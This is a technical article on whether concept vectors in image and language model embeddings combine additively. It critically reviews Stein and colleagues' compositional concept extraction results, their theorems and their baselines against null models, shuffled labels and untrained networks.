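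Trager and colleagues also passed sums of ideal words to Stable Diffusion, an image generator guided by text embeddings. Colors and objects combined well, even when the colors came from one set of captions and the objects from another. Adding a setting as a third attribute worked for "on the beach" and "on a street" but not for "underwater" or "in a volcano". These results are example images rather than measurements, although the team says it did not cherry-pick its main set.

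The most direct evidence is the squared distance between each caption's embedding and its additive approximation. Trager and colleagues report an average of 0.23 on MIT-States and 0.16 on UT Zappos, compared with 0.78 and 0.58 between two captions. Replacing the ideal words with the average of two single-word prompts raises the distance to 0.43 and 0.51, but ideal words have an advantage because they were fitted to these same captions.

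Trager and colleagues repeated the measurement with an untrained text encoder that had random weights. The average squared distance from the additive approximation was smaller than in the trained encoder, at 0.04 and 0.10. The caption vectors were also closer together, with an average squared distance of 0.10 and 0.14, so the smaller numbers don't mean the untrained encoder is more additive. But they conclude that the embeddings are already compositional to some degree before training. Captions made from a template share words, and an encoder with random weights still turns shared words into partly shared vectors. When the captions had no words in common, as with "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", or with countries and their capitals, the parallel structure appeared only in the trained encoder.

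## What did the tests on labeled datasets find?

Several methods find concept vectors without labels. If the resulting vectors don't compose, either the method missed the model's concepts or the model has no composable concepts. Stein and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart in a 2024 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They computed ground-truth concept vectors for three small labeled datasets, tested whether those vectors compose, and ran the same tests on vectors from methods that use no labels.

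| Dataset | Grid | Examples | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 3 colors × 3 shapes | 1,001 images | CLIP |
| CUB subset | 3 colors × 3 sizes | 261 of 11,788 images | CLIP |
| True/false subset | 3 topics × true or false | 1,125 of 4,127 statements | Llama-2 13B Chat |

Each CLEVR image shows a single object. The team explains on DebugML that the bird subset contains only birds labeled with exactly one of three colors and exactly one of three sizes. That leaves an average of 29 photographs for each of the nine color-size combinations.

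### Predicting a combination from its parts

Stein and colleagues tested whether concept scores compose by training a linear model for each composite concept. The model for "red sphere," for example, takes only an image's scores for "red" and "sphere" as input.

They measured success by average precision. For red spheres, for example, they ranked all the images by the linear model's output. At each red sphere in the ranking, they calculated the share of images up to and including that one that were red spheres, then averaged these shares. The average precision is 1 if all the red spheres rank above all the other images. The mean average precision is the mean of these scores over all composites.

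The comparison covered these methods:

- PCA (principal component analysis) finds perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most.
- ACE groups the embeddings into clusters and uses the cluster centers.
- Dictionary learning looks for a set of vectors from which it can rebuild each embedding using only a few at a time.
- Semi-NMF also rebuilds embeddings from a set of vectors, but with weights that are never negative.
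- Concept Transformer learns concept vectors while training a classifier.
- Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE) is the team's own method.

| Vectors | CLEVR | Birds | True/false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| CCE | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| PCA | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
| ACE | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.780 | 0.629 | 0.525 |
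| Concept Transformer | 0.575 | 0.510 | 0.428 |
| Random vectors | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that the ground-truth vectors are "reasonably compositional". Their CLEVR score is 1.000 in the table but 0.971 in the text. The text figure is probably left over from an earlier run, since an undated draft of the paper also has 0.971 in its text but 0.995 in its table. The score for the true/false subset is 0.728 in the draft and 0.625 in the published version. The published table lists an uncertainty of ±0.000 for that score, which evidently doesn't include whatever changed between the two versions.

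Random vectors score 0.568 on CLEVR, far above the score of about 0.11 that ranking the images at random would get if the nine combinations are equally common. This is probably because images with the same color and shape have similar embeddings, so the dataset forms nine clusters. Two random vectors give each image two scores, which place it at a point on a plane. A straight line can separate any cluster at a corner of the arrangement from the rest, and with nine clusters, several will be at corners by chance.

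### What a high score requires

The linear model learns to predict the label "red sphere". Stein and colleagues computed the average embedding of red spheres, but the linear model never uses it, so the test cannot show whether that average is a sum of the vectors for red and sphere.

Scores that clearly separate each concept on its own are enough to do well on these tests. Suppose red images score high on red, spheres score high on sphere, and all other images score low. A red sphere then has two high scores, a red cube or a blue sphere has one, and a blue cube has none. Adding the scores ranks the red spheres first, wherever their embeddings are.

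For example, a model could have three coordinates. The first is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is +1 for spheres and −1 for cubes. The third is +10 for red spheres and blue cubes, and −10 for red cubes and blue spheres. With equal numbers of each combination, the third coordinate averages to zero for each color and each shape, so the vector for red is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for sphere is (0, 1, 0). Both scores separate their concepts perfectly, and the test gives 1.000. But the red spheres are at (1, 1, 10) and the sum of the concept vectors is (1, 1, 0), so 98 percent of the embedding's squared length comes from the interaction between color and shape.

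Stein and colleagues prove something close to this in an appendix theorem about when concept vectors compose. They assume that the color vectors are perpendicular to the shape vectors, and that every image with a concept scores higher on that concept's vector than every image without it. They argue that the sum of the vectors for red and sphere, used as the vector for red sphere, then ranks every image of a red sphere above every other image.

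The proof has a gap, because it treats images that are not red spheres as though they were neither red nor spheres. A vividly red cube could score 0.9 on red and 0.3 on sphere, for a total of 1.2. A duller red sphere could score 0.6 and 0.5, for a total of 1.1, and rank below the cube. This is possible even if every red image outscores every non-red image on red, and every sphere outscores every non-sphere on sphere. The conclusion holds when the gaps between concepts are wide compared with the variation within them. Even then, it concerns only how the summed vector ranks images, and the average embedding of red spheres could still differ from that vector.

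### Do clean scores explain the results?

The published numbers allow a check. For each method, Stein and colleagues report how well its vectors identify single concepts, using a measure called AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results on CLEVR, next to the mean average precision for combinations:

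| Method | AUC, colors | AUC, shapes | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCE | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PCA | 0.972–0.996 | 0.971–1.000 | 0.981 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.757–0.797 | 0.992–1.000 | 0.891 |
| ACE | 0.753–0.771 | 0.998–1.000 | 0.834 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.793–0.836 | 0.998–1.000 | 0.780 |

The two methods that scored well on both color and shape did almost perfectly on combinations, and the three with poor color scores did worse. One would expect this if the test mostly measures how cleanly the vectors identify single concepts.

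Stein and colleagues instead conclude that vectors can identify concepts well without composing, because semi-NMF has an average AUC of 0.907 on CLEVR yet does badly on combinations. But 0.907 is the average of three shape scores near 1.0 and three color scores near 0.82. A linear model that scores poorly on red can't reliably tell red spheres from blue ones, even if the vectors add perfectly.

Their conclusion is still geometrically correct, as the vectors in their red-plus-blue example show. But vectors like these would also pass the test if the gaps between their scores were wide enough.

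AUC doesn't fully explain the scores on combinations, however. Dictionary learning has a lower AUC than semi-NMF for all three colors but does better on combinations, 0.891 against 0.780. This may be because combinations are scored by average precision, which depends mainly on the top of a ranking, while AUC counts the whole ranking equally. The AUCs and the combination scores may also come from different runs, because the AUC table in the draft by Stein and colleagues is identical to the published one, while the combination scores changed (in the draft, semi-NMF had 0.733 and ACE had 0.683).

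The AUCs suggest what went wrong with the colors. If ACE's clusters are the nine clumps of images, its best available vector for red is really the vector for red cubes. If shape also affects CLIP's embeddings more than color does, scores along this vector would rank red cubes first, other cubes second, other red objects third and everything else last. A random red image would then outscore a random non-red image seven times out of nine, for an AUC of 0.78, while the AUC for cubes would be 1.

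ACE's actual figures are close to this, at 0.75 to 0.77 for colors and at least 0.998 for shapes. The draft by Stein and colleagues also lists cosines of 0.999 or more between ACE's vectors and the ground-truth vectors for red cube, green cube and blue cube. So ACE seems to have found vectors for combinations of color and shape instead of vectors for colors. Its "red" doesn't combine properly with "sphere" because it is a vector for a red object of one particular shape.

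The ground-truth vectors may also have done worse on birds because their scores don't always cleanly separate images that have a concept from those that don't. Their AUC is at least 0.984 for the three colors and 1.000 for small, but only 0.923 for medium and 0.847 for large, which is hard to judge from a photograph. A weak size score would lower the test's result for large white birds even if CLIP's color and size vectors added exactly.

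On the true/false subset, the ground-truth AUC is 1.00 for all three topics and 0.91 for truth. If half the statements on each topic are true, a linear model that used only the topic would score about 0.5 on combinations, so the actual score of 0.625 is only a small improvement. It is also lower than expected from an AUC of 0.91, possibly because that AUC is computed across topics. Picking out the true statements about animals requires separating true from false within one topic, which may be harder.

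### Rebuilding each embedding

Stein and colleagues also measured how closely each embedding can be rebuilt from the vectors of its concepts. For a red sphere with embedding z, they look for the weights a and b, neither of them negative, that make this distance as small as possible:

‖z − a·R(red) − b·R(sphere)‖

The average of these smallest distances over the dataset is the reconstruction error, and lower is better.

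Stein and colleagues credit this measure to Andreas, who optimizes the concept vectors. They instead fix the vectors in advance and optimize only the weights, with a new set for every image.

Because of these free weights, a low error does not establish additive structure. A high error doesn't rule it out either. A model could combine color and shape by exact addition and still have a large error, because its embedding of a CLEVR image can also depend on the object's size, material and position, which the vectors for color and shape can't account for.

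| Vectors | CLEVR | Birds | True/false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 3.162 | 0.462 | 3.743 |
| CCE | 3.163 | 0.459 | 3.689 |
| Dictionary learning | 3.367 | 0.498 | 3.708 |
| ACE | 3.474 | 0.496 | 3.727 |
| PCA | 3.684 | 0.472 | 3.975 |
| Semi-NMF | 3.716 | 0.495 | 3.781 |
| Concept Transformer | 4.929 | 0.545 | 4.348 |
| Random vectors | 4.925 | 0.545 | 4.348 |

On the true/false subset, three of the methods without labels have a lower error than the ground-truth vectors, and so does CCE on birds. This doesn't show that their vectors are more compositional than the ground truth, because the ground-truth vectors are averages, which don't minimize this error.

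The average of a group of embeddings is the point with the smallest total squared distance from them, but it doesn't always give the smallest reconstruction error. That error uses unsquared distances and lets every image rescale the vectors, so only their directions matter. A concept might have three examples, two at (4, 0) and one at (0, 1). Their average points along (8, 1), and the examples' mean distance from that line is 0.66. A vector along (4, 0) fits the first two exactly and misses the third by 1, which halves the mean distance to 0.33, even though the vector captures nothing of the third example. Dictionary learning has an advantage on this test because it searches for vectors that rebuild embeddings well, which is nearly what the test measures.

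The errors are also not comparable between datasets, because they depend on the length of the embeddings. The ground-truth error is 3.162 on CLEVR and 0.462 on birds, but the CLEVR embeddings are also much longer. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given embedding and can rebuild almost none of it, so the error for random vectors is close to the average length of the embeddings, which is 4.925 on CLEVR and 0.545 on birds. Both sets come from CLIP, so the difference in length is presumably due to different preprocessing.

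Dividing the error for the ground-truth vectors by the error for random vectors puts the datasets on roughly the same scale. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* uses random labels in a similar way. Compared with random vectors, the ground-truth vectors reduce the error by 36 percent on CLEVR, 15 percent on birds and 14 percent on true and false statements. The labeled concepts account for less than half of what is in these embeddings, even for plain images of single objects.

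The methods also rank differently on reconstruction error than on predicting combinations. PCA came close to a perfect score for combinations on CLEVR, but its reconstruction error was among the highest, below only those of semi-NMF, Concept Transformer and random vectors. PCA's vectors are all perpendicular, whereas the centered vectors for three equally common colors add up to zero and so cannot all be perpendicular. PCA must therefore get some of their directions wrong, though its directions were apparently still good enough to rank the images.

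### Extracting concepts without labels

CCE looks for a whole attribute at a time. The design follows from an observation about the ground-truth vectors: those for colors were roughly perpendicular to those for shapes, but not to one another. In outline, the method of Stein and colleagues works as follows:

1. Choose a random subspace with few dimensions and project every embedding onto it.
2. Sort the projected embeddings into K clusters according to their direction.
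3. Adjust the subspace slightly to make these clusters tighter and farther apart.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result settles. The K cluster centers are the concept vectors for one attribute.
5. Remove this subspace from every embedding, keeping only the part perpendicular to it, and start again to find the next attribute.

On CLEVR, for example, the first round might find a subspace in which the images form three clusters by color. Removing that subspace deletes those color differences from the embeddings, so the next round can find a different grouping, such as shape. Concept vectors from different rounds are always perpendicular because each round uses only what remains of the embeddings after the earlier removals.

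Step 3 uses the silhouette score, a standard measure that compares distances within clusters with distances between them. Optimizing this score alone can produce clusters that look neat in the subspace but don't exist in the full space. CCE therefore also rewards agreement between each cluster's center in the subspace and the average of the same images' full embeddings. Without this term, the average cosine similarity between CCE's vectors and the ground-truth vectors on CLEVR dropped from 0.99 to 0.78. Replacing the silhouette score with a different clustering objective lowered the average to 0.89.

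CCE uses no labels, but it requires the number of concepts to look for as an input. On CLEVR this was set to three per round, the correct number for both colors and shapes. On the true/false subset, the listed settings are four, two and three, presumably one for each round, and they include the correct numbers for truth and topic. The settings for birds, five concepts in each of four rounds, were less helpful.

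CCE's vectors were closer to the ground truth than those of any other method:

| Method | CLEVR | Birds | True/false |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCE | 0.992 | 0.770 | 0.804 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.745 | 0.661 | 0.686 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.673 |
| ACE | 0.728 | 0.719 | 0.648 |
| PCA | 0.580 | 0.503 | 0.459 |
| Random vectors | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.024 |

These figures are average cosines. The CLEVR result is better evidence about CLIP than the ground-truth scores are. A researcher can average embeddings over any set of labels, but CCE produced almost the same vector without information about which images were red. The embeddings must therefore group images by color to some extent, at least for plain scenes that contain every combination of color and shape.

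In the draft by Stein and colleagues, CCE's vectors for the true/false subset had an average cosine of 0.876 with the ground truth, but the match differed between concepts. The vectors for the three topics matched almost exactly, with cosines of at least 0.995, while the vector for truth had a cosine of only 0.514.

CCE also depends on a balanced dataset. As Stein and colleagues removed more red images from CLEVR, CCE's vector for red moved farther from the ground truth. Real image datasets are rarely as balanced as CLEVR.

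The evidence that CCE's vectors compose better than those of other methods is more mixed. In the main table, CCE has the lowest reconstruction error of the methods that don't use labels on all three datasets. But its error on CLEVR is 3.163 in that table and 3.41 ± 0.18 in two appendix tables, and the higher figure would put it slightly behind dictionary learning. In predicting combinations, CCE is ahead only on CLEVR. PCA, ACE and dictionary learning all do slightly better on birds, and ACE does slightly better on the true/false subset.

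### Two more image models

Stein and colleagues repeated the CLEVR experiment with two other pretrained image models, a vision transformer (ViT) and ResNet-50. The ground-truth vectors scored 1.00 on combinations with the ViT and 0.95 with ResNet-50, compared with 0.64 and 0.57 for random vectors. CCE scored 1.00 and 0.92, and its vectors had average cosines of 1.00 and 0.96 with the ground truth. PCA scored 0.90 on combinations with both models, and the remaining methods scored between 0.58 and 0.80.

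The ground-truth vectors also reduce reconstruction error by similar amounts in all three models, compared with random vectors: 41 percent for ViT, 37 percent for ResNet-50 and 36 percent for CLIP. So the CLEVR results are not peculiar to CLIP. The tests on ViT and ResNet-50 did not include the bird dataset, where the ground-truth vectors had done less well.

### Concepts that nobody labeled

Stein and colleagues also ran CCE on complete datasets, which have no ground-truth vectors for comparison. They used the ten highest-scoring images for each concept to name it, then added pairs of vectors and looked at the highest-scoring images for each sum.

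This is how they found "Birds in Hands", the unlabeled CUB concept mentioned earlier, which combined equally well with "Black Birds" and "White Birds". In a collection of newsgroup posts, adding "Asking for suggestions" to "Items for sale" gave posts asking for advice on what to buy. Another vector represented text ending in an ellipsis, and adding it to "Sports" gave sports posts ending in an ellipsis.

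These examples show that some sums make sense for concepts that no annotator chose, but not how often this happens, because the examples were selected and the paper reports no success rate. Whoever names a sum also knows which concepts went into it and may see what they expect.

The names GPT-4o produced are a partial check on this, since its prompt contained only one concept's images at a time. Some fit very well. "Dogs" plus "Sleeping in various environments" gave "Sleeping Dogs", and "Seagulls" plus "Birds with food in their beaks" gave "Birds with fish in their beaks". But "Wrens" plus "Birds with food in their beaks" gave only "Wrens". Either the food was missing from the top images or GPT-4o left it out of the name.

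### Using the concepts for classification

In a more practical test, Stein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on concept scores alone. With the largest number of concepts tried, the accuracies were as follows:

| Task | CCE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species (CUB) | 76.5% | 75.8% (semi-NMF) |
| True or false statements | 87.9% | 87.5% (dictionary learning) |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 80.1% | 79.7% (dictionary learning) |
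| Newsgroup posts | 61.7% | 62.2% (semi-NMF) |

The paper says that CCE eventually outperforms every other method that doesn't use labels on every dataset, but semi-NMF and PCA score higher in its appendix on newsgroup posts. On the other three datasets, CCE leads by less than one percentage point. CCE is also slow. It took over two hours on the newsgroup posts, while ACE took 26 seconds.

Classifiers trained on CCE's concept scores did better on birds and skin lesions than those trained on the raw embeddings, by what Stein and colleagues call a large margin. They suggest that the extracted concepts may be more relevant to these tasks. But the scores are calculated from the embeddings and can't add information, so the gain must come from how well the classifier trained. A classifier can also use concept scores that don't compose, so accuracy is weak evidence for or against composition.

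### Later work

*Intrinsic Concept Extraction Based on Compositional Interpretability* (2026) uses the same definition of composing, a sum with positive weights, in a method called Hyper-Express. The method uses an image generator to learn vectors for the objects in a single picture and for attributes such as their color and material. It constrains the vectors to satisfy the definition during learning, so their success in composing is weak evidence that the generator would have represented the concepts that way without the constraint.

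*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* separately evaluated composition in CLIP and DINO, another family of pretrained image models, and found that their performance was "above-random yet imperfect". The paper takes this as a sign that additive structure is only partly present.

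## Would a model without compositional structure pass the same tests?

Stein and colleagues found that, in all three datasets, their ground-truth vectors were roughly perpendicular when they belonged to different attributes but not when they belonged to the same one. They treat this pattern as a sign that concepts compose, and designed CCE around it. But averaging and centering would produce much the same pattern in a model that had learned nothing about how colors and shapes combine.

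### What centering does to the angles

In a balanced dataset with n colors, centering makes the n color vectors add up to zero, whatever the model. The squared length of their sum is then also zero. That squared length consists of the n squared lengths plus the dot products of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs. If every color vector has length L, and c is the average cosine between two different colors, then

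nL² + n(n − 1)L²c = 0, which gives c = −1/(n − 1).

The average cosine is −0.5 for three colors, which corresponds to an angle of 120°, and −1 for true and false. If the vectors differ in length, the average can change, but each color vector must still form an angle of more than 90° with at least one other, because otherwise the vectors could not sum to zero.

None of this depends on what the labels mean. If seven vectors for the days of the week on which people uploaded the photographs had equal lengths, their average cosine would be about −0.17. With 100 color vectors, the average would be −0.01, and they would also look nearly perpendicular to one another.

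### A model with random combinations

Centering does not force red and sphere to be perpendicular. We can test whether their right angle needs a special explanation by comparing it with a null model, which is a representation without the structure being tested for. A simple null model gives every combination its own random vector, with each coordinate drawn independently from the same normal distribution. In this model, a red sphere has no more in common with a red cube than with a blue cylinder.

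With three colors and three shapes, the averages for red and for sphere each contain three of the nine random vectors. Both include the vector for red sphere, so their cosine before centering is about 1/3. The average of all nine vectors overlaps with each of these two averages by the same amount, and subtracting it cancels the overlap exactly. The remaining cosine is the chance cosine between two random directions, typically about 1/√d in size in d dimensions.

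*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) needed the same baselines for a different purpose. In its 384-dimensional embedding space, the cosine between two random directions has a typical size of 1/√384, or about 0.05, so they are usually within about 3° of a right angle. Three vectors of similar length that nearly sum to zero are about 120° apart. Random combinations therefore reproduce both parts of the pattern.

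Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, raise a similar objection to two papers on categories and hierarchies in language models. Those papers reported perpendicular concept vectors and polytopes (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional equivalents) whose corners are related concepts. Golechha and colleagues argue that these results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces", and they found similar results with random data.

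### How much a sum explains by chance

The null model also shows how well sums of concept vectors fit when there is no compositional structure. The calculation comes from analysis of variance, a standard statistical method for data in a grid. Suppose an agronomist tries three fertilizers on three varieties of wheat. A fertilizer's main effect is its average yield across the varieties minus the overall average. The interaction is the part of each yield that the overall average and the main effects don't account for, as when a fertilizer helps only one variety.

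Nine yields contain eight independent differences once the overall average is known. Two belong to the main effects of fertilizer, two to the main effects of variety, and four to the interaction. If the yields are pure noise, each independent difference accounts for the same share of the variance on average, so the main effects appear to explain half of it.

Centered concept vectors are main effects with many coordinates, and the same reasoning applies to each coordinate. If nᵢ is the number of concepts in attribute i, the expected share of variance that the additive part explains in the null model is

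(sum of (nᵢ − 1)) / (product of nᵢ − 1).

The table gives this share for several grids. The figures are derived, not measured.

| Grid | Differences the sum can fit | All differences | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| 3 × 2 (topics and truth) | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| 3 × 3 (CLEVR and bird subsets) | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 10 × 10 | 18 | 99 | 18% |
| 16 × 12 (UT Zappos) | 26 | 191 | 14% |
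| 115 × 245 (MIT-States) | 358 | 28,174 | 1.3% |

Extra dimensions make these shares more predictable but don't lower them, because chance differences average out over the coordinates. For a 3 × 3 grid in 384 dimensions, the share averages 50 percent, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

### Random combinations on the published tests

The null model can pass the test in which Stein and colleagues predicted combinations from concept scores. Suppose every image of a red sphere has an embedding close to the random vector for red sphere, and likewise for the other eight combinations. After centering, a red sphere has a cosine of about 0.5 with the vector for red and about −0.25 with those for green and blue. The cosines for shapes follow the same pattern. Adding the scores for red and sphere gives 1.0 for red spheres, 0.25 for red cubes and blue spheres, and −0.5 for blue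 cubes. Red spheres rank first, so the null model scores 1.000, as CLIP did on CLEVR.

The null model does less well at rebuilding embeddings. Its vectors for red and sphere account for half of the squared length of a red sphere's embedding, which leaves an error of √0.5, or about 71 percent of the embedding's length. The error is thus reduced by 29 percent, compared with 36 to 41 percent for the three image models on CLEVR. Real images of red spheres also differ in size and position, which would push the null model's figure below 29 percent. If Stein and colleagues centered the embeddings before this test, their results are a modest sign of additive structure in all three models.

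It is only modest because the nine averages in a real model may differ along a few directions. The share explained by chance would then vary much more than it does with independent noise in hundreds of dimensions. The reduction on birds was 15 percent, but comparing this with 29 percent means little because photographs of birds vary so much within each combination.

CCE's result on CLEVR is harder to explain by chance. There are 280 ways to divide nine combinations into three groups of three. In the null model, nothing favors grouping by color over the other 279, so a method without labels would usually find some arbitrary grouping. A group that shared two of its three combinations with the red group would have a cosine of about 0.5 with the vector for red. CCE's average cosine with the ground truth was 0.99, so CLIP's embeddings of these scenes evidently distinguish colors and shapes from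 arbitrary groups. This doesn't show that the color and shape vectors add exactly.

### A theorem about random vectors

Stein and colleagues offer a proof, their Theorem 3.1, that the pattern of angles is necessary for concepts to compose. The theorem assumes that the vector for every combination is an independent draw from a normal distribution, which is the null model above. From this assumption they derive two conclusions that hold with high probability when the space has many dimensions:

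1. At least two concepts within each attribute are not perpendicular.
2. Every concept from one attribute is nearly perpendicular to every concept from the other.

The first conclusion doesn't need the assumption of random vectors. Its proof uses only the fact that centered averages sum to zero, so it holds for any embeddings with differences to average. The proof of the second conclusion does use the random vectors. It starts from combinations that have nothing in common and shows that the pattern arises without any learned structure. It doesn't show that the pattern is necessary for composition, because that would require starting from concepts that compose and deriving the pattern.

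Corollary B.4 is then meant to show that this pattern implies composition. The argument is that the vector for "red sphere" has a clearly nonzero cosine with the vectors for "red" and "sphere", and a cosine near zero with those for the other colors and shapes. Since the "red" and "sphere" vectors are perpendicular, the corollary uses them as basis vectors and concludes that the "red sphere" vector is approximately a weighted sum of the two.

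The last step doesn't follow, because a vector can have a large component along two directions and another large component outside their plane. For example, (1, 1, √2) has a cosine of 0.5 with each of the first two axes, the same as in the 3 × 3 null model. Its projection onto the plane of those axes is (1, 1, 0), which has half the original's squared length. Likewise, the best weighted sum of red and sphere is about 45° from the random vector for red sphere. Adding dimensions doesn't improve the fit, because the explained and unexplained parts grow in proportion. The fit is worse in a 10 × 10 grid, where about 82 percent of the variance is unexplained.

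The claim about the other colors is also wrong for small grids. The proof treats the average of all the combinations as approximately zero, but with nine combinations the average is about a third as long as a single random vector. Subtracting it gives red sphere a cosine of −0.25 with green and with blue. The three color vectors sum to zero and have about the same length, so if red sphere has a cosine of 0.5 with red, its cosines with green and blue must add up to about −0.5.

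### Do concept vectors have to be perpendicular?

Neither additive structure nor the looser definition that Stein and colleagues use requires perpendicular vectors. Let red be (1, 0) and sphere be (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6, and let red sphere be their sum, (1.6, 0.8). This satisfies the looser definition with both weights equal to 1.

The example extends to a whole centered grid. If blue is (−1, 0) and cube is (−0.6, −0.8), the four sums are (1.6, 0.8) for red sphere, (0.4, −0.8) for red cube, (−0.4, 0.8) for blue sphere and (−1.6, −0.8) for blue cube. Averaging the two red combinations gives (1, 0) again, and averaging the two spheres gives (0.6, 0.8). The ground-truth procedure recovers vectors that add up exactly to the combinations but are far from perpendicular.

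In practice, perpendicular vectors are easier to read separately. With red at (1, 0) and sphere at (0.6, 0.8), the dot product of an embedding with the vector for red also picks up some of the shape. The vector (1, −0.75) avoids this, since its dot product is 1 with red and 0 with sphere, but it is 1.25 times as long as the vector for red and amplifies noise by the same factor. If the cosine between red and sphere were 0.99, that factor would be about seven.

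*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves general results of this kind. Different features can have almost parallel vectors, and the vector that represents a feature can be almost perpendicular to the one that reads it. If all the vectors must have lengths near 1, neither is possible, and different features need nearly perpendicular directions. Uselis and colleagues also prove that orthogonality is necessary, but they assume stronger requirements on how a model generalizes to new combinations.

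The part of Stein and colleagues' work that still holds is their appendix theorem on summing perpendicular vectors (Theorem B.5), provided that the scores for each concept are widely separated. In that theorem, orthogonality is part of a sufficient condition for good rankings, and the null model also meets that condition.

### Shuffling the labels

Researchers can test a real model against chance by shuffling labels, but the result depends on what they shuffle. Shuffling color and shape labels among individual images makes the average embeddings of all nine combinations nearly identical. A model that gave each combination a random embedding would easily beat this baseline, because its embeddings distinguish red spheres from blue cubes. Beating the baseline therefore shows only that the embeddings are related to the labels.

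A researcher can test whether the vectors add by keeping the nine average embeddings and shuffling their places in the grid, so that the average for red spheres might get the label "blue cube". If the original grid is much closer to additive than most shuffled ones, the null model is a poor explanation. A 2 × 2 grid is too small for this test. Its four vectors can form only three different pairings of opposite corners, so a random shuffle has a one-in-three chance of producing even a perfect parallelogram. A 3 × 3 grid has 5,040 different arrangements.

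Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) used this sort of shuffle in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. Their data were 2,458 sentences from dialogues, each with three or four labels from a list of 47, such as location or genre. They averaged the embeddings for each of the 90 combinations of labels that occur. Then they left out one combination at a time, fitted one vector per label to the remaining averages, and predicted the missing average by adding the vectors for its labels. For SBERT, a model trained to embed sentences, the average cosine between the predicted and actual averages was 0.776, compared with 0.487 when they shuffled which labels went with which embeddings. The right combination was among the five nearest to the prediction 59 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent after shuffling.

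For Llama 2, the cosine was 0.936, higher than SBERT's, but the shuffled cosine was 0.815, so the gain over chance was smaller. These embeddings share a large common part, and any prediction that includes it will have a high cosine.

### Control tasks

Research on probes has used shuffled labels for longer. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe finds grammar in a language model's embeddings or learns the task itself. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorizing each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

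A linear probe on ELMo, an early language model, got 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorizing. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

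The same idea could provide a control for composition. An analyst could put red cubes, green spheres and blue cylinders into an invented category A, then sort the other six combinations into B and C so that each category contains every color and every shape once. If color and shape add exactly, the centered vector for A is zero, because the three colors cancel, as do the three shapes. In the null model, the vector for A is about as long as the vector for red. The analyst could then compare the invented attribute with color and shape.

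Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a very clear difference between real and shuffled labels in small networks that track the state of a sequence, such as whether a count is odd or even. On this parity task, probes were at least 99.97 percent accurate on the real labels. On labels shuffled between sequences, the probes averaged between 49.8 and 50.2 percent, where guessing gives 50. On the hardest combination of task and network, accuracy was still 93.8 percent on real labels, compared with about 18 percent on shuffled labels.

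*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more targeted shuffle. Its probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Transplants of states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the success labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, with an average gain in AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent for CLEVR would be to shuffle colors among the spheres and, separately, among the cubes, which prevents a probe from using shape as a clue to color.

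Good performance on a control task can be hard to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through prompts scored 74.5 percent on random part-of-speech tags, so it looked like the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that embeddings contribute nothing to predicting random labels. The random tags depend on the word's identity, which an embedding normally contains.

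### Untrained networks

A highly selective probe can still find information that was already in the input before the model processed it. Researchers can check for this by running the same analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making this check a formal statistical test. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to emotion because they had not corrected for multiple comparisons.

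The test repeats the whole analysis on B randomized copies of the network. The p-value is (1 + the number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1). Twenty copies are enough for a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048, if the real network scores higher than all of them.

The paper applies this to BERT, a language model, by comparing it with 100 randomized copies. Linear probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than chance at every layer of the trained network, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomized copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already available from the identity of each word and survives a pass through random layers.

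In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The word embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation. After passing through layers with random weights, they still accounted for about 38 percent. The final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training improved the predictions, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

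In their tests of composition, Stein and colleagues use a baseline that replaces the concept vectors with random ones but keeps the trained model, so it can't show how much structure CLIP would have before training. Red pixels differ from blue ones in any network's input, so an untrained image encoder might already separate the colors of plain CLEVR objects. Trager and colleagues tested an untrained text encoder and found that its embeddings already had some additive structure.

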